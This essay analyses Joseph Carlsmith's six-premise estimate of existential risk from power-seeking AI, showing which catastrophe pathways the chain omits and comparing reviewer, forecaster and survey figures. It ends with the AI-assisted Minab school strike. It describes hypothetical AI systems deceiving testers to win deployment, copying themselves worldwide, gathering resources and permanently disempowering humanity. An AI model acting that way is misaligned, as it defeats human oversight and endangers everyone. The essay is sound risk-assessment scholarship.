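# AI catastrophe pathways that a chain of premises leaves out or counts twice

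## The six-premise argument and what each premise requires

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or permanent subjection to some other power. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause one, and a few have tried to estimate the probability. One method is a premise chain, in which the estimator splits the story of the catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps are true, and multiplies the probabilities. This makes it easy to see where two people disagree. However, a catastrophe may happen without one of the steps, and the steps may overlap, so that a single piece of evidence changes the answer twice.

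The main case here is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. It sets out six premises about AI systems that seek power over people. Carlsmith multiplied the premises' probabilities and got about a 5% chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

That 5% does not include the following scenario. By 2060, narrow, specialised programs do nearly all the work that anyone wants to automate, and companies see little to gain from AI agents that make long-range plans. A university group builds such an agent anyway, out of curiosity, and gives it internet access to see how it fares. The agent turns out to have goals that its makers did not intend. It copies itself onto machines around the world, gathers money and computing power, and takes permanent control. Carlsmith worries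 about exactly this sort of outcome, but the multiplication leaves it out because his second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, is false in this scenario.

### The premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith judges each premise after the first on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The table paraphrases the premises. "APS system" is his term for a highly capable AI that plans in pursuit of objectives and understands what power would do for it.

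| | Premise (by 2070) | Credence, April 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
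| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

He asks readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and the highest figures he found plausible gave a total of about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell from it which of those estimates had changed.

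The argument is still in use. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the same six premises as his target and attacks the usual support for premises 3 and 4. He drops the conditions and treats each premise as a free-standing claim. This is fine for judging whether a premise has good support, but it would cause errors in a probability calculation. The 65% for premise 4 assumes that the first three premises hold. Without that assumption, premise 4 should get a lower probability, because it cannot be true unless premise 1 is.

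### Which systems count

To be an APS system, an AI has to meet three conditions together.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It needs only some of these skills, and Carlsmith says he leans toward including weaker systems that might not threaten anyone on their own.

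Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. A system qualifies if treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever goes on inside it. MuZero, a program that learns how a game works and uses that knowledge to plan its moves, qualifies. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that writes a good business plan on request, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective of its own.

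A system has strategic awareness if the model it plans with is broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it got more computing power or resisted being switched off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

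These definitions allow a collection of programs to count as one system. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates the strategic work of its chief executive with a suite of tools. One tool predicts earnings, another drafts plans, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks. The suite plans strategically even though no single tool does. So the argument can cover a catastrophe that results from many simple programs, but not if the programs, taken together, do not plan or do not understand what power is useful for.

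Premise 2 is also broader than the word "incentives" suggests. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, then in Carlsmith's usage there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, the premise can be true if nobody especially wants strategic planners but the most efficient training methods produce them. His 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that specialised or modular systems that don't together form an APS system will do nearly everything people want.

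### Misaligned behaviour and power-seeking

Premises 3 and 4 depend on a distinction between unintended and misaligned behaviour. Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged a stock, its designers did not intend the loss, but the program is not misaligned, because it was pursuing the right goal. Carlsmith compares this kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

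Misaligned power-seeking is even narrower. His example of misalignment without power-seeking is a program that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies town A but leaves town B without power. The objective is wrong and people may die, but the program is not trying to gain more control or to stop engineers from removing it, so the argument does not cover this case.

Carlsmith counts a system's behaviour as misaligned only if its designers did not intend it, so a system that seizes control of a country because its designers told it to is not misaligned. If designers release a system despite thinking it quite likely to grab power, Carlsmith counts the resulting behaviour as unintended, though he admits that this choice "isn't particularly principled". He also has no rigorous account of when a failure comes from a system's objectives and when it comes from something else. This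 hardly matters for most scenarios, but whether the argument covers a borderline one can depend on how the reader interprets these distinctions.

Misalignment alone also gives the argument little support. Thorstad points out that if misalignment means having an undesirable goal, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, yet nobody expects that system to take over the world. The argument's defenders need to explain why flawed objectives would lead to a bid for power on a catastrophic scale, and Thorstad thinks they have not adequately done so.

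Premise 3 uses the standard of practical PS-alignment, where PS stands for power-seeking. A system is practically PS-aligned if it never seeks power in misaligned ways on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. The stricter standard, full PS-alignment, covers every input that the laws of physics allow. A system that would seize power only if it were put in charge of a weapons factory is not fully PS-aligned, but it is practically PS-aligned if nobody ever puts it in charge of one. Practical PS-alignment therefore depends on both the system and its surroundings. Developers can secure it by limiting what the system is able to do, giving it short-term goals, or controlling the situations it meets. The difference between the two standards is the main reason Carlsmith gives premise 3 a probability of only 40%. He expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult but finds the difficulty of practical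 PS-alignment much harder to judge.

### Attractive to deploy, and deployed

Premise 3 compares two engineering tasks. The second is to build a system that would seek power if deployed but is at least "superficially attractive" to deploy. That phrase addresses the objection that people do not release plainly misbehaving systems on purpose, because such systems are not useful. If house-cleaning robots kept killing people's cats, for example, the company that made them would probably be unprofitable, and not many cats would die.

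The worrying systems are the ones that look good before deployment. Carlsmith describes several ways this could happen. A system might deceive its testers to gain the influence that deployment would bring. It might behave well in testing without any deception, then meet conditions that the tests didn't cover. Or the developers might see the danger and deploy the system anyway, for profit or for fear that a rival will deploy first. The condition excludes dangerous systems that nobody would choose to release, including any that escape their test environment by themselves, which he calls unintentional deployment.

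Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building safe and unsafe APS systems, so it can be false in a world that is still dangerous. If building a safe system takes only slightly more work than building an unsafe one, "much harder" is false and the chain stops at its third step. But if hundreds of groups can build these systems, some may skip even that small amount of extra work, and one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith emphasises that as the number of developers grows, it becomes more likely that some will be careless or overconfident.

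Deployment is the point when a system leaves development and testing and gains real-world influence. This influence can be indirect, as when people carry out the system's instructions. Carlsmith knows that the change is often gradual but treats it as a single moment for simplicity.

### Damage, disempowerment and catastrophe

The $1 trillion in premise 4 is in 2021 dollars and covers all the offending systems together. For comparison, Carlsmith cites Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, and Chernobyl, which cost about $770 billion. The threshold excludes hardly any existential catastrophes, since an event that disempowered humanity would easily exceed it. The phrase "because of problems with their objectives" excludes far more. A trillion dollars of damage from software faults, or from weapons that did exactly what their owners wanted, would not make premise 4 true.

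He gives premise 4 a 65% chance, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and alert people. He gives premise 5 a 40% chance. Disempowering nearly everyone would be a far larger failure than causing as much damage as six hurricanes, and people might bring the problem under control before it went that far.

Premise 5 requires the disempowerment to be permanent, so a takeover that people later reverse does not count. The disempowerment must also reach nearly all of humanity, which appears to exclude a world where a small group of people keeps control with the help of AI. And it must result from the misaligned power-seeking in premise 4, so a loss of human influence with some other cause does not qualify. But no single system has to disempower humanity by itself. Because the premise refers to power-seeking "in aggregate", many uncoordinated systems could satisfy it between them.

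Carlsmith puts the last premise at 95%, but it can still be disputed. Someone who expected the AI systems in charge to create a good future might deny that human disempowerment is a catastrophe. Carlsmith's premise concerns disempowerment that nobody chose. He thinks it might turn out to be right for humans to share power with AI systems, provided that they choose to do so and understand what they are doing.

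### Two kinds of omission

Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound, even for existential catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. In a note, he gives three examples of such catastrophes in which a premise is false. Dangerous APS systems might gain real-world influence by accident, even though they were never attractive to deploy. People might build and release them without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity. Or systems that do not meet the APS definition might seek power in misaligned ways. To allow for cases like these, he would raise the 5% by "a percentage point or two", an adjustment he calls unprincipled.

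He went further in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the forum post that announced the report. He said there that premises 2 and 3 were the most likely to be false in a power-seeking catastrophe, because he considered premise 1 fairly weak and thought that basically any such scenario implies premises 4 to 6. He did not think the exceptions made up more than about 50% of the risk. That is a much bigger concession than a percentage point or two, since a 50% share would mean as much risk outside the premises as inside them. His claim about premises 4 to 6 also conflicts with the third example in his own note. Premise 4 is about deployed APS systems, so it is false if systems of some other type do all the damage.

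All of these are in-scope omissions, meaning catastrophes caused by misaligned power-seeking, the subject of the argument, in which at least one premise is false. Leaving them out makes the total too low as an estimate of the risk the argument is about. Carlsmith's wording makes this easy to miss. At the start of the report, the 5% is the probability of a catastrophe in which all six premises are true. At the end, after the multiplication, it is the probability of catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI. Rob Bensinger, commenting under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, noticed that the report treats these as roughly the same thing, which is right only if in-scope omissions are negligible.

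An out-of-scope omission is a kind of catastrophe that the argument was not meant to cover. Carlsmith explicitly sets aside scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways" and scenarios in which misalignment without power-seeking leads to existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes pathways beyond those the argument covers. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and Hadshar classes misaligned power-seeking as one type of loss of control. She adds that some scholars have described a further pathway, through interactions among many agents.

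Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking systems because, he argues, a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has and will not resist when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it became existential. He may be right, but this is a claim about how large the other risks are, and none of the six premises covers it.

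Leaving those risks out limits the estimate's scope and is not in itself a mistake, but the estimate becomes misleading when someone quotes it as covering all existential risk from AI. Something like this has happened to the 5% figure. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary written for a course project and later re-edited with Stephen McAleese, describes the report as an estimate of "the level of existential risk from AI" and gives the result as a roughly 5% chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the figure already included misuse.

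One of the first commenters on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition of the risk lowers the estimate by moving some dangers into a neighbouring category, and that readers may take false comfort from the result. The commenter suggested that anyone who estimates one type of AI risk also publish an estimate for all AI risk. This seems sensible, and it would require only one more number from the author.

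In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. He did not tie this estimate to 2070 or the six premises, and his wording does not limit it to power-seeking. He may well have been more worried than he was in 2021, but the difference between this estimate and his earlier 5% does not measure how much his view changed.

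## How to calculate what the premises leave out

A catastrophe follows a left-out pathway if at least one of the six premises is false when it happens. The residual probability is the chance of catastrophe by any left-out pathway. Estimating the probability of each pathway and adding up the results is unreliable, because nobody has a complete list of pathways and one disaster can belong to several of them. The premises are a short, fixed list, so it is easier to sort possible futures by which premise fails and then estimate how likely catastrophe is in each group.

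### Sorting futures by the first failed premise

Take any future and go through the premises in order until one turns out to be false. That is its first failed premise. In the scenario with the university group, people can build APS systems but have little incentive to, so the first failed premise is premise 2. Premise 3 may be false there as well, but this makes no difference to the sorting. Each future goes into exactly one of seven groups, one for each premise and one for the futures in which all six hold. The total probability of catastrophe is then

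P(catastrophe) = p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆ + f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + f₄c₄ + f₅c₅ + f₆c₆

where p₁ to p₆ are the probabilities of the premises, f₁ is the probability that premise 1 fails first, c₁ is the probability of catastrophe if it does, and so on. The first term needs no c, because premise 6 already says that the outcome is an existential catastrophe. The other six terms add up to the residual probability.

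We find f for a premise by multiplying the probabilities of all the earlier premises by the chance that this one is false. With Carlsmith's numbers, the probability that premise 3 is the first to fail is 65% × 80% × 60% = 31.2%. The table lists all seven groups, with an invented example of a catastrophe for each of the first six.

| First failed premise | The world by 2070 | Probability | A catastrophe that would belong here |
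|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can affordably build APS systems. | 35% | Terrorists use a narrow AI tool to design a pathogen. |
| 2 | People can build them but have little incentive to. | 13% | Researchers build one out of curiosity and lose control of it. |
| 3 | Incentives are strong, but safe systems are not much harder to build. | 31.2% | A careless developer skips the small amount of extra work. |
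| 4 | Safe systems are much harder to build, but misaligned power-seeking never does $1 trillion of damage. | 7.3% | Countries fight a war with AI weapons that obey their owners. |
| 5 | The damage passes $1 trillion, but humanity is not permanently disempowered. | 8.1% | People regain control after a struggle that ruins civilisation. |
| 6 | Humanity is disempowered, but this is not a catastrophe. | 0.3% | A separate disaster strikes a world that benign AI systems run. |
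| None | All six premises hold. | 5.1% | The catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument. |

The premise chain supplies every f but no c. Anyone who quotes 5% as the total risk has in effect set all six c's to zero.

The probabilities for the later premises can't fill this gap. The 40% for premise 3, for example, applies only where incentives are strong, so an estimator has to reconsider how hard alignment would be in group 2, and then each later step.

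The formula works for any definition of catastrophe. The c's are small if only misaligned power-seeking counts and larger if misuse and war count too, but the f's stay the same.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar method with only two groups. It splits the probability of an existential outcome into a part where a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe happens and a part where it doesn't, and gives gradual permanent disempowerment as an example of the second. It also warns that when both the catastrophe and an existential outcome occur, the catastrophe may not have contributed to the outcome. Sorting by first failed premise has the same limitation. A disaster in group 2 happens in a world with weak incentives, but the weak incentives may not have contributed to it.

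### What Carlsmith's adjustment implies

The six groups with a failed premise contain 94.9% of the probability. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5%, which implies that, on average, about 1–2% of the futures in those groups end in a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070. This low rate fits his statement that he would be far less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false.

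The rate should vary a lot between groups. In group 1 nobody can affordably build APS systems, so a power-seeking catastrophe would probably have to come from systems that fall short of the definition. In group 4 misaligned APS systems do less than $1 trillion of damage, which nearly rules out a takeover by them. Carlsmith expected premises 2 and 3 to be the ones that fail in a power-seeking catastrophe. Groups 2 and 3 together have a probability of 44.2%, and if the whole adjustment comes from them, between 2.3% and 4.5% of those futures end in a takeover.

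His forum comment says the exceptions make up no more than about half of the risk, which allows for much more than a percentage point or two. If they made up exactly half, they would add another 5.1 percentage points, and nearly 12% of the futures in groups 2 and 3 would end in a power-seeking catastrophe. If they added only a point or two, they would make up between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the total risk. The two statements are compatible, since a point or two is his best guess and about half is his upper limit, but they imply very different levels of danger when alignment is easy.

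For AI catastrophes of every kind, the average c must also include misuse, war and other harms. If it reached just 5.4%, or about one future in eighteen, the futures outside the premises would carry as much risk as the futures inside them. Carlsmith did not try to answer whether it is that high, and the question remains open.

Group 5 is the hardest to judge. In these futures, misaligned systems have caused more than $1 trillion of damage, but humanity has not permanently lost its power. Humanity might recover fully, but Carlsmith also describes a compromise in which people share power with misaligned systems because they can't remove them or won't accept the consequences of doing so. He says that things would probably be dire by that point, and he doubts that the arrangement would be stable. Premise 5 is false as long as people keep some of their power, but the future could still be much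 worse than it might have been.

The 2070 deadline also affects the groups. If developers first manage to build APS systems in 2072 and lose control of them in 2075, that future belongs to group 1 and counts as one without a catastrophe. So part of the 35% is the probability of a catastrophe after 2070. Carlsmith says that a later date would raise his numbers, and a reader who wants the risk over a longer period would have to re-estimate the premises rather than add to c₁.

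In an appendix, he restates the argument in positive terms, giving the probability that each premise is false. The multiplication is the same as before, and it gives about a 95% chance of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report". This is the combined probability of the first six groups in the table. It would be the chance of survival only if every c were zero.

### If the first two premises are already true

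A reader in late 2026 might think that APS systems are affordable to build and that there are strong incentives to build them, which would settle premises 1 and 2. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not Carlsmith's own estimate, sets both premises to 100% and keeps his other numbers.

Groups 1 and 2 disappear. The first premise to fail is premise 3 with probability 60%, premise 4 with 14%, premise 5 with 15.6% and premise 6 with 0.5%. All six premises hold with probability 9.9%, almost twice the original figure.

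The residual still covers about 90% of all futures, but two thirds of it is now in group 3, where building a safe system is not much harder than building an unsafe one. With the original numbers, group 3 was only a third of the residual, and the largest group was the one where APS systems never became affordable. It is reasonable to assume that very little would go wrong in that group, at least from power-seeking. This is much harder to assume about group 3, where APS systems exist and people have strong reasons to use them.

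Each percentage point of c₃ now adds 0.6 points to the total risk. If 5% of the futures in group 3 end in catastrophe, they add 3 points, nearly a third as much as the six premises do. At 16.5%, they add as much as the premises. The 16.5% figure is the same with the original numbers, because setting the first two premises to 100% enlarges group 3 and the final group by the same factor.

The illustration probably understates the change in at least one way. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 averages over every arrival date for APS systems before 2070, and he remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling a system's objectives. Someone who thinks the systems have arrived early should expect less of that progress, and so may want to raise the probability of premise 3 as well. The links between premises are a separate problem from the residual, but they affect the size of each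 group.

### A coherence check on the small numbers

The adjustment of a point or two is small enough that ordinary rounding could swamp it. Carlsmith's appendix makes it possible to test this, because it contains a second version of the argument with only three premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still superficially attractive to deploy (35%).
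3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The short version has no premise about incentives, and it combines the last three premises of the long version into one. If all six premises of the long version hold, all three premises of the short version hold too. The short version also covers takeovers in worlds with weak incentives, so it can't be less probable than the long one. But the short version's estimates multiply to 4.6% (65% × 35% × 20%), while the long version's multiply to 5.1%.

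Carlsmith reports both results as about 5%, and the half-point difference does not harm his argument. The difference comes from the final step of the short version, which he put at 20%. The last three premises of the long version multiply to 24.7%, and to be consistent with this, the final step of the short version has to be at least 22.6%, even if no takeover ever happens where incentives are weak. Carlsmith seems to give most of his probabilities to the nearest five points. If he had chosen 25% for this step, the short version would have come to 5.7%, without the inconsistency.

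This rounding from 20% to 25% changes the total by 1.1 percentage points, which is as large as the low end of his adjustment for everything the premises leave out. He was right to call the adjustment unprincipled and to say that small differences are not meaningful. His "a point or two" is best read as a judgment that the omitted risk was smaller than the main estimate, not as a measurement.

The short version does add one piece of information about the residual. Carlsmith says he lowered the probability of premise 3, that alignment is much harder, from 40% to 35% because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. If premise 3 has a 40% chance when incentives are strong, and there is an 80% chance that they are strong, its chance when they are weak must be about 15%, since 80% × 40% + 20% × 15%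 = 35%.

This limits how much one kind of left-out pathway can add. Futures with weak incentives have a probability of 13%, and premise 3 is true in 15% of those, which makes about 2% of all futures. Even if all of them ended in a takeover, they would add only 2 percentage points. In most group 2 futures, premises 2 and 3 are both false. But the 15% is a product of rounding, and it would have been 20% if he had said 36% instead of 35%.

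### What reviewers put outside the premises

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities for some or all of the premises. For most of them, the overall figure is the product of the premise probabilities, apart from rounding, so it excludes the residual.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, is the clearest exception. His six probabilities multiply to 30%, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at roughly 35–40%. The difference is 5–10 percentage points, compared with Carlsmith's one or two, but the two aren't directly comparable because Carlsmith adjusted only for power-seeking, while Lifland's figure also includes misuse and all other causes. One of his objections to Carlsmith's report was that its premises don't cover cases where someone deploys a system that was never even superficially attractive to deploy.

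Lifland's numbers look more worrying as a rate. He agreed with Carlsmith on a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build APS systems in time. If few of his extra catastrophes happen in those futures, nearly all of them happen in a separate 35% of futures, where APS systems can be built but a later premise fails. Between 14% and 29% of that second group would then end in catastrophe. On this view, a world with APS systems would be very dangerous even if another premise failed.

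Another reviewer gave premise probabilities that multiply to 44%, but an overall estimate of 65%. This 21-point gap may not all be residual either, because the reviewer worried that splitting an argument into many steps makes the answer too low, and may have raised the overall estimate to correct for that.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more pessimistic than Carlsmith. He gave the three steps of the short version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought this was somewhat too low, partly because he put extra probability on catastrophes that don't quite satisfy all three steps. When Carlsmith asked which ones, Soares mainly named the unintentional deployment of dangerous systems that nobody found attractive, along with a general category of strange and surprising ways for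 some clause in the conditions to be false.

Soares gave no number for this extra probability, but his other figures imply that it is small. The three steps account for 77%. Another 15% covers the case where APS systems don't become possible by 2070, which he said held most of humanity's chance of survival. That leaves about 8%. So for someone as pessimistic as Soares, left-out pathways can't change the total much, even if they are very likely to lead to catastrophe wherever they are possible. They matter far more for people whose premises multiply to a few percent, as Carlsmith's did.

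Soares also tried the six-premise version, using off-the-cuff numbers, and got 69%. The 8-point gap between the versions comes from giving slightly different answers to the same questions. For example, he put the difficulty of alignment at 95% in one version and 90% in the other. He suspected that the longer format pulled his answer down. The gap doesn't measure the catastrophes that the longer list leaves out, because he gave the incentives premise a probability of 100%, and removing a premise that is certain to be true doesn't let in any new scenarios. Whatever the cause, his two estimates for the same argument differ by about as much as the largest residual his figures allowed.

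Carlsmith defended his premises to Soares on much the same grounds as in his forum comments. He added that the first premise is close to necessary for the argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and that the main AI takeover stories involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He could think of scenarios that "slip through the cracks", where the incentives are too weak or where alignment is easy but people still get it wrong. He did not think these came close to accounting for more than half of the probability of power-seeking doom.

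This is a good answer to the objection that the premises miss most of what they were meant to cover. But it relies on scenarios that people have already imagined, and Soares's second category was about surprises. If most writers on the subject have imagined takeovers that involve strong incentives and difficult alignment, this may be because those takeovers are the most likely, or because the field has spent its time on them. The reply also doesn't cover catastrophes without power-seeking.

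### Two forecasts that do not subtract

Superforecasters, people with very accurate forecasting records, also reviewed Carlsmith's report for the forecasting company Good Judgment. In the final aggregation, from May 2023, they gave a 1% chance that all six premises would be true and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. Because the two estimates come from separate sets of questions, the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that the premises miss five sixths of the risk.

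For the second question, forecasters had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. They then estimated the probability that humanity would "either go extinct or have had its future potential drastically curtailed" by 2200 because of a loss of control of AGI. The 1% estimate is not conditional on any particular technology arriving, and it covers only the years up to 2070.

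The same group gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance. Multiplying that by the 6% gives 2.4%, a rough figure for both happening. This is about 1.4 points above the original 1%. The difference has to cover 130 more years as well as any routes to losing control that the premises exclude, and the numbers don't show how much belongs to each. The 1.4 is also uncertain because the forecasters thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI by 2070, so the two questions are partly about different systems.

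The group's median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of its overall figure. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the product of medians generally differs from the median of the products. But some individuals also gave overall probabilities far from the product of their own answers. One forecaster's answers to the premises multiply to 0.4%, but the same person gave an overall probability of 15%. That forecaster may have counted scenarios outside the premises, distrusted the method, or misunderstood one of the questions.

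A similar problem affects the forecasts of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland helped to start. Its members gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe comes first, and a 38% chance of existential catastrophe of any kind from AI, provided that someone develops AGI by 2070. The 13-point difference doesn't reliably measure the risk from misuse and other causes, because only the second figure assumes that AGI arrives. The group's forecasts for its arrival were 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100, so the chance by 2070 was presumably between these. Removing the assumption turns 38% into something between 12% and 28%, and most of that range is below the 25% for takeover alone.

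### Surveys that divide the risk among scenarios

Asking people directly how they divide the risk would give better evidence. In August 2020, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations answered a survey that did this, out of 135 people who were sent it. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible.

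Three of the scenarios were about misaligned AI. In the first, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, many systems learn in training to seek influence and eventually take it from humans. In the third, which is slower, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence. The other scenarios were a war that AI makes worse, deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war, and a catch-all for everything else.

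The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined probability of 50%. If half of all AI catastrophes have other causes, doubling an estimate that covers only misalignment gives the total, so Carlsmith's 5.1% would become about 10%. In general, if a share s of the risk lies outside the premises, the total is the product of the premises divided by (1 − s). The true s may be higher than 50%, because the misalignment scenarios may also include cases that the premises leave out. For example, the slow scenario involves losing only some influence, which might not satisfy premise 5, and in either of the other two, a system could take over without anyone having had strong incentives to build it.

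The respondents disagreed too much for anyone to use this as a correction factor. At least one person gave each scenario 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant picking numbers at random. The catch-all option had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had never been written up in public. This gives some support to Soares's suspicion about surprises and is another reason to avoid building a residual estimate from a list of known pathways.

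Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. AI takeover accounts for 22 percentage points of this. Another 9 are for most humans dying from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15 are for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. More than half of the total is therefore outside takeover, and by his estimates about 31% of the futures without a takeover still go irreversibly wrong. This figure can't be used directly in Carlsmith's formula, because Christiano was using a broad idea of failure and a takeover in his sense need not satisfy all six premises. But it is far above an average of 1–2%, which suggests that the choice of which catastrophes to count matters more than rounding.

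Newer surveys have done little to settle the matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that data are still lacking on which scenarios AI experts find most plausible. The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each have a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if people carry on as usual. The five risks they expected to do the most severe harm included dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and the concentration of power.

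These ratings can't be added up to get a residual. The risks overlap, since a dangerous capability could also make a weapon or a cyberattack possible, and 18 risks of more than 10% each would add up to more than 100%. The threshold for a catastrophe is also far lower than the threshold for an existential one. A million deaths would count, as would a loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

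## Harm from systems that do not pursue objectives

The first five premises concern AI systems that plan, or the power that such systems seek. A catastrophe that began with another type of program would not make those premises true, and it could happen even if nobody ever built an APS system. It therefore belongs to the residual probability, and it could fall into any of the six groups with a failed premise.

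### What falls outside agentic planning

Carlsmith's model example of agentic planning is a person working out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then making the trip. Many useful programs don't plan and act in this way. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour, and a predictor estimates something unknown, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity. Neither selects its output based on what will happen once someone reads it. Writing plans only on request usually doesn't count as agentic planning either, even though the plans describe how to reach a goal.

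Carlsmith gives translation, protein classification and predicting human responses as examples of tasks that didn't seem to need planning at the level of performance AI had reached in 2021. He expects any APS systems to arrive alongside a wide variety of other AI systems, which could have large effects themselves and might help people manage the dangerous ones.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a system plans toward objectives. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complicated strategies over long games, but Carlsmith thinks it an open question whether it represents the long-term consequences of its moves. A program trained to predict text could be planning internally, and its text might not reveal this. A system that can only answer questions can still fall under the APS definition, since it may plan its answers. Self-driving cars do plan, but Carlsmith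 doubts that they model enough of the world to have strategic awareness, which the APS definition also requires.

### Acting on a wrong output

The simplest route to harm starts when a system gives a wrong answer and someone relies on it for a decision where mistakes can kill people. If nobody catches the error before the action goes ahead, the harm follows. The system does not need a goal, because the people who trust it act on its answer.

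Something like this may have happened in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war there, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which lets military staff plan strikes in a single program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven runs Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

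The extent of AI's responsibility for the Minab strike is disputed, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review described a cascade of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

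Semafor's sources blamed people instead. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But people who relied on old records and did not compare new images with earlier ones could easily have mistaken the school for a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The people preparing the strike missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information properly.

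*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part Claude had played in the strike on the school. Amodei said this use of Claude did not violate the company's policies because a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a human made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If the military's records still listed the school as part of a base, software that relied on them could recommend it as a target without malfunctioning, and an officer could approve the recommendation for the same reason. People planning the same strikes more slowly, without Maven, might also have missed the mistake. O'Connor compares Minab with a 1988 incident in which an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 passengers.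 The crew had little or no AI, and investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

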